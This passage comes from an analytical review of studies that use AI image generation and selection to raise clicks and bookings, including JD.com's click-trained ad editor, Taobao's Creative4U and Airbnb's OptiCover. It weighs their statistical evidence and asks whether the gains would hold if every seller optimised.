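The Amazon choices add up to 612, but the paper reports 708 choice sets, six for each of the 118 recruits. The other 96 answers were probably blank. The paper's logit model of choice has a coefficient of 1.038 for the generator, and including the 96 sets with no image chosen gives 1.03, while leaving them out gives about 1.10. If so, the generator's share is 42% of the choices people made, or 36% of all sets, both well above the 25% expected by chance.

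The Airbnb result is weaker. Willingness to book was 0.77 points higher for the generator than for the other three models combined, but Stable Diffusion's low ratings account for much of this. The generator led Flux, the model it is built on, by 0.23 points. With 347 ratings split evenly between four models, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.2, so the lead could be due to chance.

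Neither survey compared the edited pictures with the original photo on the same question, so the host cannot tell from the results whether any edit is better than the original. Participants saw several versions of one product or room, whereas a guest scrolls through different rooms and sees one cover photo for each. They also spent no money and saw only a few images. Their realism ratings show whether a picture looked believable, but a picture with an invented window can look believable, and nobody visited the room to check.

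Advertising researchers use similar measures. *Picture Perfect* (2025), published in the *Journal of Marketing*, is from the same team as *Automated Alignment*. The University of Hamburg's summary, *New Paper in the Journal of Marketing* (2025), reports that image models trained for goals such as attention or buying interest often produce ads that work better than traditional ones. The survey measures in the earlier working paper by Jansen and colleagues, which also covered brand associations, may well predict sales, but people answer such questions before they have to pay.

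### JD.com's experiment with real clicks

Zhang and colleagues used real clicks both to train and to test their system, Evolving Creatives with Clicks (ECC). It edits existing ads instead of generating new ones and uses no reward model.

1. The team paired a low-click and a high-click image of the same product. GPT-5.5 compared them and wrote edits for the weaker one, guided by the 28 attributes linked to clicks. This produced 101,699 training examples.
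2. An open vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, learned to suggest such edits from the weaker image alone. Each example contained only one to three randomly chosen edits, because copying a popular ad does not improve every detail.
3. The trained model wrote several suggestions for each ad. Image-editing software carried them out, professionals checked the results, and JD.com showed them to shoppers.
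4. For each ad, the team paired a suggestion that led to a higher click rate with one that led to a lower rate. The resulting 68,704 pairs were the data for DPO.

They also added a penalty to DPO. Changing the order of independent edits does not change the finished picture, so the model should consider both orders equally likely. The penalty is

$$\left(\frac{\ln p(Y^+)}{|Y^+|}-\frac{\ln p(\tilde Y^+)}{|\tilde Y^+|}\right)^2,$$

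where $Y^+$ is the better suggestion, $\tilde Y^+$ is the same suggestion with its edits shuffled, and the vertical bars denote length.

The online test lasted a week and covered 44 product categories and about 20 million showings. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview made the edits for every method, so the methods differed only in the edits they suggested. The table shows the change in click rate relative to the original ads and the average rank the images received from four automatic judges of image quality (lower is better).

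| Source of the suggestions | Click gain | Aesthetic rank |
|---|---|---|
| ECC | 6.86% | 2.55 |
| Gemini | 5.52% | 3.27 |
| GPT | 3.25% | 3.40 |
| DPO, edits shuffled in all examples | 1.29% | 2.63 |
| DPO, edits shuffled in a third of examples | 1.12% | 2.66 |
| Plain DPO | 0.68% | 3.03 |
| JD.com's earlier method | 0.20% | – |
| Original ads | 0% | 3.48 |

ECC's lead over plain DPO is too large to be sampling error. Its lead over Gemini is less certain, because the paper gives no error margins. If the eight groups shared the showings equally, the standard error on that 1.34-point lead would be about 0.4 points at a click rate of 5% and 0.9 points at 1%. The 20 million showings also supplied the training pairs, so the comparison either had fewer showings or reused some from training. Reuse could make the trained models look better than they are, because they may have learned from chance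 variation in the clicks.

Even with real click data, plain DPO apparently taught the model the order of the text instead of which edits attract shoppers. After training, the model favoured the better suggestions over the worse ones by a margin of 0.0213, but shuffling the edits in the better suggestions cut the margin to 0.0003.

That problem does not fully explain ECC's success, though. DPO with every example shuffled kept a margin of 0.0191 on the same check, close to ECC's 0.0197, but its click gain was less than a fifth of ECC's.

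The aesthetic ranks did not match the clicks. They favoured plain DPO over Gemini, although Gemini's gain in clicks was eight times as large. The comparison is rough, because the ranks average 3 and ranking seven versions would give an average of 4, so most groups probably contained about five versions.

How well a model predicted clicks was also a poor guide to how well it edited images. When Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini which of two images of a product had the higher click rate, it was right 49% of the time, but its edits raised clicks by 5.52%.

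The earlier method's 0.20% gain does not necessarily contradict the 7.4% gain in Chen and colleagues' test, because the two figures have different baselines. The 7.4% is relative to images from the same system before click training, and the 0.20% is relative to the ads already in use. If those ads got 100 clicks and the untrained system's images got 93.3, a 7.4% improvement would bring the images to 100.2, which is 0.20% more than the ads. The earlier method was also designed to describe backgrounds for a pasted product, not to write instructions for an image editor.

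### From clicks to bookings and purchases

JD.com's test measured only clicks. *Creative4U* (2025) reports a month-long test on Taobao, another Chinese shopping site, that also counted purchases. Its model, trained on about 7,000 image pairs that people had judged, picks the best of many AI-generated ad images. Compared with random picks, its choices raised the click rate by 7.07% and the conversion rate, usually the share of clicks that lead to a purchase, by 2.48%, so some of the extra clicks probably led to purchases. When Taobao's live ranking system also chose among the selected images, the gains fell to 3.75% and 1.69%, since that system already corrects some poor choices.

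A single host can't run such a test, because detecting a 10% improvement in a booking rate of 2% per view takes about 78,000 views of each photo, by a standard rule of thumb. Airbnb has enough traffic, and Guy and colleagues randomly assigned visitors to see either the hosts' own cover photos or the ones OptiCover chose.

| Test | Visitors | Clicks (95% interval) | People who booked (95% interval) |
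|---|---|---|---|
| Home page | about 10 million | +1.5% (1.3 to 1.8) | not reported |
| Search, same cover for every search | about 10 million | +0.32% (0.16 to 0.48) | +0.075% (−0.14 to 0.29) |
| Search, cover matched to the guest's filter | about 1 million | +0.14% (−0.24 to 0.52) | +0.35% (0.01 to 0.69) |

In the matched-cover test, a guest who filtered for pools saw a photo of the pool. Bookings rose, although clicks barely changed. In the same-cover test, clicks rose without a detectable change in bookings. Guy and colleagues conclude that matching the photo to the search can matter more than maximising clicks. The evidence is weak, because the gain in bookings is only just significant and the two tests' booking results differ by little more than one standard error.

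OptiCover uses only photos that hosts have uploaded, so it cannot add a window that the property lacks, but it can still choose a misleading photo, such as one of a nearby beach. A vision-language model therefore compares riskier candidates with the host's caption and description, and removes those that do not seem to show the property. Without this check, 5.3 times as many unrepresentative photos got through. The published results do not include guests' reviews, so they do not show whether the selected covers matched what guests found on arrival.

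### When every seller optimises

As with photo layouts, a test on one listing can greatly overstate what a platform would gain. Suppose 125 people are considering a trip. Ten equally attractive listings get 10 bookings each, and the other 25 people stay at home. If choices follow the conditional logit and one host's new photo raises that listing's utility by 0.2, the host's bookings rise to 12.0, a gain of 20%. Most of the extra guests come from the other nine listings. If all ten hosts make the same improvement, each gets 10.4 bookings, a gain of 4%, all from people who would have stayed at home.

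The closest real evidence comes from OptiCover's search test in which each listing had the same cover for every search. Visitors in the treatment group saw new covers on many listings at once, much as they would if many hosts had optimised. Guy and colleagues found that the additional clicks mainly moved bookings from some listings to others. Even this design is imperfect, because when a visitor in one group books a flat, nobody in the other group can book it for those nights.

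Zhang and colleagues expect ECC to bring JD.com about 117 million yuan of extra revenue a year. That estimate would be right only if the extra clicks were not diverted from other ads on the site.

A gain from distinctiveness is even less likely to last. If thousands of hosts add the same kind of rug, flowers and wall art, each photo could still score as unusual compared with the old photos while looking much like the other new ones. A demand function fitted to the old market would keep predicting extra demand that no longer exists. By contrast, a pool photo shown to a guest who wants a pool remains useful to that guest even when every other host does the same.

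A platform could measure the effect of widespread adoption by randomising whole markets. For example, it might offer the generator to every host in some cities and to none in others, then compare total bookings, refunds and reviews over several months.
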